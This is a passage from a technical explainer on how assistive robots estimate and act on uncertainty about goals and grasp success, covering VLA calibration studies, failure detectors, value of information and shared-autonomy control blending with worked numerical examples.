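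These proofs are only as reliable as the robot's model of the room. If the camera places the glass 30 centimetres too far away, a proof will be valid for the model but wrong about the actual room. A search that runs out of time proves nothing, and the many motion planners that try random positions can miss a narrow route. Even when a complete search finds no route, a different plan may work. If the mug blocks every path to the glass, for example, the robot may need to move the mug first.

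A successful check is weaker evidence than a failed one. A plan doesn't show that the grip will hold, because the action description usually assumes that "pick up the glass" works. Learned policies also come without such descriptions. Quartey trains skills that generate a motion and predict which facts will be true afterwards, so that a planner can combine the skills and compare the predictions with what happens. These predictions are also learned and can be wrong.

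### Success rates learned from past attempts

A robot can generalise from old attempts to new scenes by learning a *value function*, V(s). If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the value of a state is the chance of succeeding from there. Success has value 1, an unrecoverable failure has value 0, and every other state has the average value of the states that may come next:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

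Suppose the robot grasps the glass with probability 0.8 and, after a successful grasp, delivers it with probability 0.9. If the grasp fails, the glass tips over with probability 0.5, which ends the task. Otherwise the robot can try again. The probability of success, V, then satisfies V = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 × V, so V = 0.8 before the grasp. V rises to 0.9 once the robot is holding the glass and falls to 0 if the glass tips over.

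In practice, a neural network learns V from recorded attempts. Its input is the camera image, the arm's position and the goal, and its training target is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Training can minimize the *Brier score*, (q − y)², where q is the predicted chance of success and y is the outcome. The average score is lowest when q equals the true chance of success. If the robot delivers the glass half the time, a prediction of 0.5 gives an average score of 0.25, and a prediction of 0.9 gives 0.41.

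Value functions from reinforcement learning need some care, because they often discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a certain success 50 steps away has a value of 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61. Anyone who reads this as a probability will conclude that the robot is worse at slow tasks. (SayCan, a robot planner that weighs a language model's suggestions by learned values, depends on this kind of reading.)

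A learned value also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The Beta belief would be narrow for a familiar glass and wide for a new one, but an ordinary value network outputs a single number, which could be 0.5 for both.

### Why varied actions are a poor sign of failure

Many robot policies sample their motions, so the same camera image can produce a different motion each time. A robot can sample ten motions from one image, measure how much they differ, and treat a wide spread as a sign of uncertainty. This method is attractive because it needs no record of failures and no model of the physics.

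The spread of sampled motions can be a misleading measure of whether a robot will succeed, because there are often several good ways to pick something up. Suppose half the motions reach for the handle of a mug and half for the opposite rim, 10 centimetres away, with a spread of 0.5 centimetres around each target. The standard deviation of all the motions is then about 5 centimetres, although every one of them may work. If a policy that learned only from mugs is instead given a glass, all ten motions might reach for the same missing handle and fail, even though they agree to within 0.5 centimetres.

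The formula for success explains both cases. The spread depends only on π, while success also depends on T and on whether the result is what the person wanted.

Hagenow and Shah (2025), in *REALM*, use the spread of sampled motions to choose what kind of help a robot should request. They acknowledge that a robot whose policy was trained on several valid motions may ask for help unnecessarily, but argue that their method still has some value because it keeps the person's input small. The method also sorts the motions into groups and measures the spread within each. For the mug, using two groups reduces the spread from 5 centimetres to 0.5, so the robot can offer a choice between the handle and the rim. However, a small spread within each group doesn't show that either grasp will work.

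In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested eight measures of uncertainty on three VLA models. One measure was the variation across four runs of the model on the same input. Each model attempted four simulated tasks, each in 500 scenes. Only 908 of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, and engineers rated the successful ones as high, medium or low quality.

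In six of the twelve combinations of model and task, the repeated runs were identical, so the variation was zero in good and bad attempts alike. In one of these combinations, the model OpenVLA failed to pick up objects 93.6% of the time. In the other six, the correlation between low variation and high quality ranged from −0.25 to 0.68. The repeated runs also added 2.9 seconds to a decision by the model SpatialVLA that otherwise took 0.75 seconds. Valle and colleagues recommend against using this measure.

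The other measures did better, though none worked in every case. Jerkiness, measured as changes in the speed or acceleration of the commanded motion, had a moderate to strong correlation with quality in 8 of the 12 combinations. For measures based on the model's internal probabilities, the relationship with quality could reverse from one task to another. With the model π0, a high-quality success was scored as more uncertain than a failure in about 8% of pairs on the task of picking up an object, and in 80% of pairs on the task of stacking one object on another. The two tasks used different robots and differently trained versions of π0. A threshold chosen on the first task would have stopped many of the best attempts at the second.

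Smoothness can also be misleading, because some failed attempts scored very well when the robot never moved, perhaps having failed to find the object. Valle and colleagues suggest also checking that the robot moved a minimum amount.

Changing the policy slightly is another way to produce disagreement. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes making small changes to a model's weights and comparing the resulting actions. This is meant to detect missing knowledge, since training has presumably constrained the model's behaviour less in unfamiliar scenes. The signal is better motivated than ordinary sampling noise, and it would be nonzero even for a deterministic policy. But a small weight change could also produce disagreement by switching the policy from one good grasp to another.

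### How closely VLA confidence matches success

Many VLA models write each movement as a series of *tokens*, much as language models do with text, and give every possible token a probability. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether the average probability of the chosen tokens can serve as an estimate of success. An estimate is *calibrated* if

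P(success | confidence = c) = c

for every c, so that 80% of the attempts with a confidence of 0.8 succeed. Nothing in the training guarantees this. The token probabilities describe the next movement, and a model might well give two equally good grasps a probability of 0.5 each.

Zollo and Zemel used four VLA models and four suites of simulated household tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO. Each suite had ten tasks with 50 starting arrangements, for a total of 500 attempts. Together with compressed versions of OpenVLA, this made 22 combinations of model and suite. They recorded the confidence before the first movement, sorted the attempts by confidence into 12 equal groups, and calculated the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

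ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) |success rate in group m − mean confidence in group m|

Here n_m is the number of attempts in group m and N is the total number of attempts. The table gives five of the results. The last column is p(1 − p), the Brier score of a forecaster who always predicts the overall success rate p for that suite. Lower is better for both error measures.

| Model and suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of constant forecast |
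|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

Models that succeed more often are not always better calibrated. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of its attempts on the Spatial suite, yet its confidence was off by 16 percentage points on average. Most of that error must be underconfidence, because a model that almost always succeeds has little room to be overconfident. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on the suites where they succeeded more often, while UniVLA and NORA showed no such clear pattern.

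In all 22 combinations, the model's confidence had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast equal to the suite's success rate. The comparison is a little unfair because the constant forecast requires knowing that rate, but a robot could estimate it from a few dozen earlier attempts. Before the first movement, these robots would therefore have predicted success about as well or better by using their past success rate. A low ECE can hide this, because a robot that always states 0.88 on tasks where it succeeds 88% of the time has an ECE of zero even though its confidence gives no indication of which attempts will fail.

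Zollo and Zemel tried two corrections. The first averages the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, which reduced OpenVLA's ECE on the Spatial suite from 0.088 to 0.053. In three of the twelve combinations they report for this correction, it brought the Brier score just below that of the constant forecast. The second uses attempts with known outcomes to fit a separate curve for each dimension of movement, such as turning the wrist or closing the gripper. This reduced the ECE by up to almost 20% compared with the alternatives, including a single curve for all dimensions.

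The robot's confidence became better calibrated until about halfway through the task, when the gap in confidence between successful and failed attempts was also generally widest. After that, calibration levelled off or got worse. A policy can still assign a high probability to its next movement after knocking over the bottle it was supposed to place on a rack, because the tokens represent only that movement, not whether the bottle ends up on the rack. All of these attempts were in simulation, with models fine-tuned on the same kinds of task, so calibration errors may well be larger in a real kitchen.

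### Predicting the outcome with a world model

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what the robot would observe after a sequence of actions. Many recent ones generate video. The robot gives the model the current image and a planned motion, generates, for example, 20 possible futures, and counts how many end with the glass in the person's hand. If 14 do, the estimated probability of success is 0.7. Because this estimate depends on predicted outcomes, it can be low even when the policy is confident, such as when it reaches for a handle that isn't there.

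Its main weakness is that the videos can be wrong in a consistent way. Suppose the robot succeeds half the time, and the world model shows success for 95% of the attempts that would succeed but also for 40% of those that would fail, perhaps because its training data included few slipping glasses. The estimate will then approach 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.675. Generating thousands of videos will make the robot more certain of this estimate without bringing it closer to the true rate of 0.5.

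A partial remedy is to train the world model to estimate its own errors. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) added a small network that takes a video model's internal features as input. For each small piece of the compressed video, it predicts the probability that the error is below a chosen threshold. The network is trained with penalties such as the Brier score, which are lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are correct. In one test, the video model generated a green object that appeared from nowhere in the robot's gripper, and the network marked that region as doubtful. Such an error could lead the model to predict success for a grasp that would fail.

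Mei and colleagues tested three versions on recordings of a real WidowX arm and report low calibration errors for all of them. Confidence should fall as the video's error rises, giving a negative correlation. The correlation was −0.373 for the version with a fixed error threshold and −0.172 for the version with an adjustable one. The third version sorted errors into ranges, and its correlation was positive until the researchers limited the analysis to smaller errors, which gave −0.130. They attribute the positive correlation to a shortage of large errors in training, since most pieces of the video are easy to predict. For the same reason, a low average calibration error can be a poor guide to calibration on the few pieces where the gripper meets the glass.

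They also recorded 50 real trajectories under unfamiliar conditions, ten each for new backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects and changes to the gripper's appearance. In the examples they show, the regions marked as uncertain match the visible mistakes. But their theoretical guarantee doesn't cover these conditions, and they didn't measure whether the robot's task succeeded. A robot would still need a way to convert uncertainty about parts of a video into a probability of delivering the glass.

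### Watching the attempt

Failure detectors work while the robot is moving. At each step t, they calculate a score s_t and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold h. The score can come from camera images, planned actions or the policy's internal features, and it doesn't have to be a probability.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals to catch policies that are consistently wrong. A VLA model usually plans several actions, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap. The detector checks whether the overlapping parts agree. It also measures how far the model's internal features are from those in its fine-tuning data, which can reveal an unfamiliar scene even when the plans match. It needs no examples of failure, which can be expensive or unsafe to collect. However, a robot may still be able to do the task in an unfamiliar scene, such as one with a new tablecloth.

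A detector that does learn from failures may learn to recognise them after they happen instead of predicting them. After a glass falls, for example, the images show a fallen glass, so a detector trained on them may learn to spot spills. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, train their detector only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure. A small network reads the VLA model's internal features at every step, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The training and test data come from 3,180 attempts. A VLM set the failure times from the videos, so its mistakes carry over into the results.

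They scored each detector by the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100%, and one that flagged attempts at random from the first step would score 20%. These are the results for their detector, for SAFE (an earlier detector that learns from whole failed attempts), and for a simple measure of distance from past successes and failures:

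| Test | New detector | SAFE | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 with the model π0.5, familiar tasks | 75.1% | 75.5% | 85.7% |
| LIBERO-10 with the model π0.5, new tasks | 47.9% | 34.9% | 40.2% |
| Simulated tasks needing a new skill | 39.0% | 30.1% | 15.9% |
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 47.6% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| Real robot, new task | 25.8% | 25.1% | 19.6% |

Training a detector on the period before the failure seems to help with new tasks in simulation. On the real robot, the advantage nearly disappears, and none of the three detectors does much better than chance on a new task.

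Podolinsky and colleagues also choose the threshold to keep two rates within set limits, the rate of false alarms and the rate of failures caught too late or not at all. If the calibration data can't support both limits, their method returns no threshold. It returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the limits. In the remaining runs, both limits held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of those runs, compared with at most 21% of all 14 runs for an earlier method that always returns a threshold. Part of that difference probably comes from leaving out the hardest runs, since the new method's percentages cover only the 7 to 10 runs in which it set a threshold.

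How much an alarm means also depends on how often the robot fails. If a fraction f of attempts fail, and the detector catches a share β of the failures and wrongly flags a share α of the successes, then by Bayes' rule

P(failure | alarm) = fβ / (fβ + (1 − f)α)

A detector with β = 0.6 and α = 0.2 raises an alarm on 60% of failed attempts and 20% of successful ones. If the robot fails half its attempts, 75% of the alarms are correct. If it fails one attempt in ten, only 25% are correct, and a person who has asked for a drink will see the arm stop unnecessarily three times for every failure the detector catches.

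## Why the two uncertainties enter a decision differently

A robot that is unsure which drink a person wants can plan for an average of the possible goals, and this gives the right plan under fairly broad conditions. Averaging is less reliable when the robot is unsure how often its grip holds, because planning with an average success rate often gives the wrong plan.

### Averaging over goals

Take a fixed policy π, and let d_π(s, a) be the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s. With R(s, a) as the reward for doing so, the policy's expected return is

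V_π = Σ_{s,a} d_π(s, a) R(s, a)

The visits d_π depend on the policy and on the transition probabilities T. They don't depend on R, because a fixed policy moves the arm in the same way whichever drink the person has in mind. If the robot is unsure of R but knows T, then

E[V_π] = Σ_{s,a} d_π(s, a) E[R(s, a)]

A policy's average return over the possible goals equals its return under the average of their reward functions. The robot can therefore average the rewards first and then solve a single planning problem, even if the person might want any of twenty drinks on the table.

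In the running example, the person wants the mug with probability 0.6 and the glass with probability 0.4, and the robot can carry them with probabilities 0.95 and 0.5. Suppose that delivering the right drink is worth 1, the wrong drink −0.2, a drop −1 and declining the request 0. The average reward for delivering the mug is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.52, so fetching it is worth

0.95 × 0.52 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.444

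Working through the goals separately gives the same answer. Fetching the mug is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 if the person wants it and 0.95 × (−0.2) − 0.05 = −0.24 if they don't, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × (−0.24) = 0.444. The glass has an average reward of 0.28, so fetching it is worth 0.5 × 0.28 − 0.5 = −0.36. A robot that can't find out anything more should fetch the mug.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for any finite MDP. They studied a program that watches an expert act and infers a probability distribution over the rewards the expert might be pursuing. Their proof writes the values of all the states as

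V_π = (I − γT_π)⁻¹ R

where T_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, I is the identity matrix and γ is a discount on later rewards. The matrix in front of R doesn't contain R, so the value is linear in the reward. They define a policy's loss as the gap between its value and the value of the best policy for the true reward. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss.

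*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes an objection to using the mean reward. Choi and Kim showed that the best policy for the mean reward can be inconsistent with what the expert did, and they prefer the single most probable reward function. But the policy for the mean can still be the best choice on average. For example, moving the arm forward between two drinks can be best on average even though nobody who wanted either drink would steer that way. This is a defect if the aim is to imitate the expert, but not if the aim is to lose as little as possible while unsure.

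### Averaging over success rates

Suppose a robot has to move three plates, and the job counts as done only if all three grasps succeed. Its success rate per grasp is either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal odds, and it is the same for all three plates. The average rate is 0.7, so a robot that plans with the average expects to finish the job with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. The true probability is

(0.9³ + 0.5³)/2 = (0.729 + 0.125)/2 = 0.427

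This error can change the decision. If finishing the job is worth 1, failing is worth 0 and leaving the plates for a carer is worth 0.4, the robot should move the plates itself, but a robot that plans with the average rate will leave them.

Using the average success rate for every grasp gives the wrong answer because each grasp is evidence about the next one. The first succeeds with probability 0.7. If it does, the probability that the rate is 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64, and the chance for the second grasp rises to 0.757. By the time the robot is about to lift its third plate, it has already lifted two, so the chance for the third is 0.806. The probability that all three succeed is therefore 0.7 × 0.757 × 0.806 = 0.427. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (Su and Petrik, 2024) makes the same point about planning in general. The state an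 agent is in is evidence about which model of the world is right, so a planner shouldn't evaluate that state with its initial probabilities.

Planning with the average can also be too optimistic. If the robot needs only one success in three harmless attempts, a rate of 0.7 predicts 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, but a rate of 0.5 would leave many more triple failures than the average suggests:

| Task | Predicted from the average rate | True probability |
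|---|---|---|
| One grasp | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Three grasps, all must succeed | 0.343 | 0.427 |
| Three grasps, one success is enough | 0.973 | 0.937 |

A single grasp introduces no error, which is why the drink example could use 0.95 and 0.5 directly. The error arises when the same unknown rate matters more than once. In Ramachandran and Amir's formula, the matrix (I − γT_π)⁻¹ equals I + γT_π + γ²T_π² + …, so it contains T_π multiplied by itself, and the average of a square generally isn't the square of the average. If the three plates had separate success rates, and learning one revealed nothing about the others, 0.343 would be correct.

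For the three plates, the error is 3 × 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.084, where 0.04 is the variance of the success rate. If the two possible rates were 0.72 and 0.68, the variance would be 0.0004 and the error less than 0.001. Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, report that in larger problems, too, planning with average parameters may be nearly optimal when the candidate models are similar, and that its disadvantage tends to grow as they differ more. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* gives Mannor and colleagues' general correction to a policy's value, whose leading terms depend on how uncertain the robot still is about the transition probabilities. Practice reduces that uncertainty, so the average becomes safer to plan with even if the robot's grip doesn't improve.

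If both the goal and the success rates are uncertain but independent of each other, the robot can still average the rewards. It needs to keep the full range of possibilities only for the success rates.

### The cost of finding a plan

When only the reward is uncertain, maximising the average return is an ordinary MDP, for which efficient methods exist. The problem is much harder when the dynamics are uncertain. *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, by Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, shows that finding the single policy with the best weighted average return across several models is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

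The policies in that problem depend only on the current state and the time. A policy that also uses the results of earlier grasps can in principle do better, because those results are evidence about the success rate, but finding the best such policy requires solving a POMDP. In Su and Petrik's experiments, existing algorithms for policies with memory did worse than their own memoryless method, so the theoretical advantage of memory can be hard to obtain.

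Uncertainty about goals and uncertainty about dynamics differ most in computational difficulty when the robot maximizes average return. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) studied the more cautious aim of finding the policy with the best return that the robot can guarantee with, say, 95% probability. This problem is NP-hard in general for uncertain rewards as well as for uncertain transitions. It becomes manageable if the robot's uncertainty about rewards follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the transitions are known.

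Results on worst-case planning are similarly mixed. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) assumed that only a limited number of states can turn out worse than expected. They showed how to find the best policy in polynomial time when only the rewards are uncertain, although the general problem can be intractable. Their policies may choose actions at random, however. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) showed that the problem is NP-hard for policies that always take the same action in the same state, even when a single reward at the end of the task may deviate.

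Even so, uncertain dynamics can greatly increase the computation that planning requires. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Chen and Bowling that draws N possible models and focuses on the k in which a policy does worst. When only rewards are uncertain, the number of situations the planner must distinguish grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of steps. When transitions are uncertain as well, it grows exponentially with the number of steps, because the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far. With ten states, four actions and five steps, the formulas give 50 situations when only rewards are uncertain and about a billion when transitions are too.

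### When the robot avoids risk

A robot that plans for the average reward treats a sure 0.52 and a gamble averaging 0.52 the same. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which is about inferring what a designer meant from the reward they wrote down, raises this as a problem because the robot estimates its uncertainty about the reward but doesn't use that estimate when choosing what to do. The paper proposes choosing a trajectory that does well under the worst plausible reward.

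In the drink example, the worst case for fetching the mug is that the person wanted the glass, and the robot's reward is then −0.24. Declining gives 0 whatever the person wanted, so a worst-case planner declines. If delivering the mug were worth 0.52 to everyone, fetching it would be worth 0.444 in every case, and the same planner would fetch it. The average reward is the same in both situations, so a robot that avoids risk needs to know more than the average reward.

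Worst-case planning also needs a common zero for the different goals. Suppose the designer adds 0.3 to every outcome for a person who wants the glass. This doesn't change what is best for that person, and it adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the average value of every option, so a planner that maximises the average does the same as before. But the worst-case value of fetching the mug is now 0.06 and that of declining is 0, so the worst-case planner switches to fetching the mug. *Inverse Reward Design* warns of this sensitivity. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions that the scale can be anchored by comparing each state's reward with that of a chosen baseline. For an assistive robot, doing nothing is a natural baseline, though it isn't harmless if the person is thirsty.

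Caution about feasibility can stop a robot from attempting tasks that it should attempt. In the three-plate example, the probability of finishing is 0.729 if the grip is good and 0.125 if it is poor, so the robot can guarantee only 0.125 with 95% probability. A robot that maximises this guarantee leaves the plates for the carer, although moving them itself is better on average. Planning for the strict worst case is even less useful. If the robot starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as possible, no number of successful grasps rules out a rate close to 0, so the worst case never improves. A cautious robot therefore has to ignore some very unlikely possibilities to lift anything.

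### When requests depend on what the robot can do

Averaging goals and success rates separately also assumes that they are independent. If they aren't, the expected return has an extra term:

E[V_π] = Σ_{s,a} ( E[d_π(s, a)] E[R(s, a)] + Cov(d_π(s, a), R(s, a)) )

The covariance is positive if the robot reaches an outcome more often when the person wants it more. That could easily happen if people request only what they think the robot can do. For example, someone who remembers the robot dropping a glass might ask for the mug instead.

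Ramachandran and Amir model the expert as noisily rational, like the joystick user earlier. The expert takes an action with probability proportional to exp(αQ*), where Q* is the value of taking that action and then continuing optimally, and a higher α means fewer mistakes. Q* depends on the transition probabilities, which their method takes as known, so inferring what someone wants relies on assumptions about what will work.

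In this calculation, the request itself is the person's action, α is 2, and the person knows whether the arm can hold the glass. The arm either always holds it or always drops it. To someone who wants the glass, asking for it is worth 1 if the arm can hold it and −1 if it can't, while asking for the mug is worth −0.24 either way. That person will ask for the mug with probability 0.08 if the arm can hold the glass and 0.82 if it can't.

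A robot that hears "the mug" should therefore lower its probability that the person wants the glass from 0.4 to 0.05 if it can hold the glass, but only to 0.36 if it can't. If it can't, the request is very weak evidence of which drink the person would have liked. If the arm later gets a better gripper, the robot shouldn't treat a long record of requests for the mug as proof that the person prefers it.

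A request can also be evidence about feasibility. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that it can hold the glass, hearing "the glass" from this person raises that probability to 0.83. A robot that uses its overall success rate of 0.5 would underestimate its chances when someone asks for the glass. This depends on how much the person knows about the arm. A user who has never seen it work gives the robot no information about its grip, and someone who overestimates the arm may ask for the glass and be disappointed.

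### What a question or a test grasp is worth

But if the robot can ask, its later movements can depend on the answer. Under the policy "ask, then fetch what the person names", the robot delivers the glass mostly to people who want the glass, so the policy makes d_π and R correlated. Planning with the average reward leaves out the robot's gain from this correlation. The same applies in an assistance game, where the robot learns about the goal from what the person does.

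*Value of information* measures the gain. It is the expected value of the best action after the robot learns something, minus the value of the best action without it:

VoI = E_o[max_a E(value of a | o)] − max_a E(value of a)

Here o is what the robot observes, such as the answer to a question. Before subtracting any penalty for getting the observation, the value of information is never negative, and it is zero if the same action is best after every possible observation.

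Suppose asking a question reduces utility by 0.05, because it takes time and annoys the person, and the answer is always truthful. The robot can also make a test grasp, which reduces utility by 0.05 too, by lifting the glass a centimetre off the table, where a slip does no harm. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be able or unable to carry this glass, and the test shows for certain whether it can.

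If the robot asks and the answer is "mug", fetching the mug is worth 0.90. If the answer is "glass", carrying the glass is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, bringing the mug is worth −0.24, and declining is worth 0, so the robot can do no better than 0. Asking first is worth

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.05 = 0.49

compared with 0.444 for fetching the mug at once. The answer itself is worth 0.54 − 0.444 = 0.096, of which the question uses up about half. The gain comes entirely from not bringing the mug to someone who didn't want it.

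Suppose the robot tests the glass without asking. If the test fails, the robot fetches the mug. If the test succeeds, the robot can certainly deliver the glass, but the person probably wants the mug, so delivering the glass is worth only 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.28. Fetching the mug is still worth 0.444. The robot therefore fetches the mug after either result, so the test is worth nothing, and running it reduces the expected value to 0.394.

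After the answer "glass", the same test is valuable. With probability 0.5 the robot learns that it can carry the glass, which is then worth 1, and otherwise it declines. The test raises the value of this branch from 0 to 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The whole plan is worth

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.67

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Fetch the glass at once | −0.36 |
| Decline | 0 |
| Test the glass, then fetch the mug whatever the result | 0.394 |
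| Fetch the mug at once | 0.444 |
| Ask, then act | 0.49 |
| Test the glass, then ask, then act | 0.64 |
| Ask, then test only if the answer is "glass" | 0.67 |

Evidence about feasibility can thus be useless until the robot knows the goal. Testing before asking is 0.03 worse than asking first, because 60% of the time the robot tests a glass that nobody wanted.

A test can be worthwhile even when the robot is uncertain of the goal. With these payoffs, a successful test changes the decision when the probability that the person wants the glass is above 0.47, and the test is worth running when that probability is above about 0.51. At 0.4, the test wouldn't help even if running it had no downside.

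The result also depends on why the success rate is 0.5. If success is pure chance, the test is as pointless as a practice carry with a familiar glass, and the robot's best option is to ask without testing, which is worth 0.49. With an untried glass, for which one success moves the estimate to 2/3, carrying is worth 1/3 after a successful test. The robot declines after a failure, so asking and then testing is worth 0.54 + 0.4 × (1/6 − 0.05) − 0.05 = 0.537, still slightly better than asking alone.

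Many robots choose what to find out by how much uncertainty each option would remove. Here the question removes 0.97 bits and the test grasp removes 1 bit, so a robot that follows this rule would test the glass first, which is the worse order. *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* (Javdani, 2017) criticises such methods for reducing uncertainty indiscriminately. In its example, a robot has to push a button on a microwave whose position it knows only roughly. If the same forward push would hit the button in all of the microwave's likely positions, the robot can stop measuring and push.

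Hagenow and Shah's method, which chooses a type of help based on the spread of the robot's motions, has a similar limitation because it doesn't consider how bad a wrong action would be. They deliberately left out a reward function so that the method would work with more kinds of policy. This is a real advantage, since an assistive robot is not usually given payoffs for different drinks. But without payoffs, the robot can't tell which uncertainties matter.

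Value of information is hard to use for a different reason. Choosing the best set of tests is intractable in general, so robots often pick one test at a time. Javdani explains that this greedy approach has guarantees when tests have diminishing returns, meaning that what the robot learns never makes another test more useful. The test grasp violates this condition, since its value before costs rises from 0 to 0.5 when the person says "glass". If the question cost 0.10 instead of 0.05, a greedy robot would skip it because the answer alone would be worth only 0.096. The robot would then fetch the mug for 0.444, even though asking and then testing would be worth 0.62. Javdani's own methods instead use related measures that do have diminishing returns, with the aim of learning just enough to make a decision.

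*Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, by Delage and Mannor, also considers an agent that can spend money, time or computation to reduce its uncertainty about the model. For an assistive robot, a question takes the person's attention while a test grasp mostly takes the robot's time, so using the same penalty of 0.05 for both is a simplification. Someone who finds speaking tiring might set the penalty for a question much higher.

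The robot shouldn't always resolve uncertainty about the goal first, either. Suppose it already knows that it can't carry the glass, and that the person would rather have the wrong drink than none, so the wrong drink is worth 0.2 instead of −0.2. Bringing the mug to someone who wanted the glass is then worth 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.14, which is better than declining. Asking which one the person wants has no value here, because the robot should fetch the mug whatever the answer.

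## Combining both uncertainties in one confidence score

A robot needs payoffs and a lot of computation to work out what each question or test grasp is worth, and it often lacks both. Several well-known systems use a simpler method, which multiplies a score for the goal, p, by a score for the robot's ability, q. If the goal and the outcome are independent, pq is the probability that the robot will succeed at what the person wants. In the running example, pq is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 for the mug and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the glass.

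### How much control to take

In shared autonomy, the arm's movement m is often a blend of the person's input x and the robot's own action y:

m = (1 − α)x + αy

The robot's share of control, α, is 0 when the person steers alone and 1 when the robot does. Many researchers had let α rise as the hand approached an object, because the robot is then more likely to have identified the right target. Others argued for the reverse, since small errors in the camera or the arm matter most in the last few centimetres. Li and colleagues call these the positive and negative policies, and blame the field's conflicting results on rules that ignore part of the uncertainty. Their own rule multiplies two confidences:

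α = conf_in(d) × conf_au(d)

conf_in(d) = erf((1 − d/D)/a)

conf_au(d) = erf(d/b)

Here d is the distance from the hand to the inferred target, and D is the distance at which the robot starts to help. The function erf rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The robot infers the target from the person's gaze and hand movements, and a is larger if those inferences have been less accurate in the past. Similarly, b is larger if the camera and arm are less accurate. Confidence in the person's intent rises as the hand nears the target while confidence in the robot's autonomy falls, so α follows a bell-shaped curve. With illustrative values of D = 20 cm, a = 0.5 and b = 4.7 cm, it looks like this:

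| Distance to target | Confidence in intent | Confidence in autonomy | Robot's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 16 cm | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 10 cm | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 5 cm | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 2 cm | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0 cm | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes about the same share of control at 16 cm as at 2 cm. At 16 cm it isn't sure which object the person wants, and at 2 cm it isn't sure exactly where that object is.

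Li and colleagues compared the three policies in a simulation where a person and a robot arm with a screwdriver had to reach six bolts. To simulate mistakes about intent, they made the robot aim at the wrong bolt for up to 10 seconds. To simulate errors in autonomy, they shifted the robot's estimate of each bolt's position by up to 10 centimetres. They tested six levels of each type of error, giving 36 combinations, and each policy made 600 approaches per combination.

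The bell-shaped policy had the best success rate in all 36 combinations, though it often tied. With accurate positions, all three policies succeeded every time except with the longest mistakes about intent. Any error in position cut the positive policy's success rate to below 20%, because the robot took over near its estimate of the bolt's position and held the screwdriver there. The other two policies still succeeded every time except with the longest mistakes about intent.

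With those longest mistakes, the success rates of the bell-shaped and negative policies rose as the position errors grew. Li and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of uncertainty affect each other. A plausible mechanism is that a robot less confident in its own accuracy takes less control, so it does less harm while aiming at the wrong bolt.

The bell-shaped policy was faster than the negative one in 22 of the 36 combinations. The negative policy was faster when both kinds of uncertainty were low. It gives the robot most control at the start, when even a misplaced target is in roughly the right direction.

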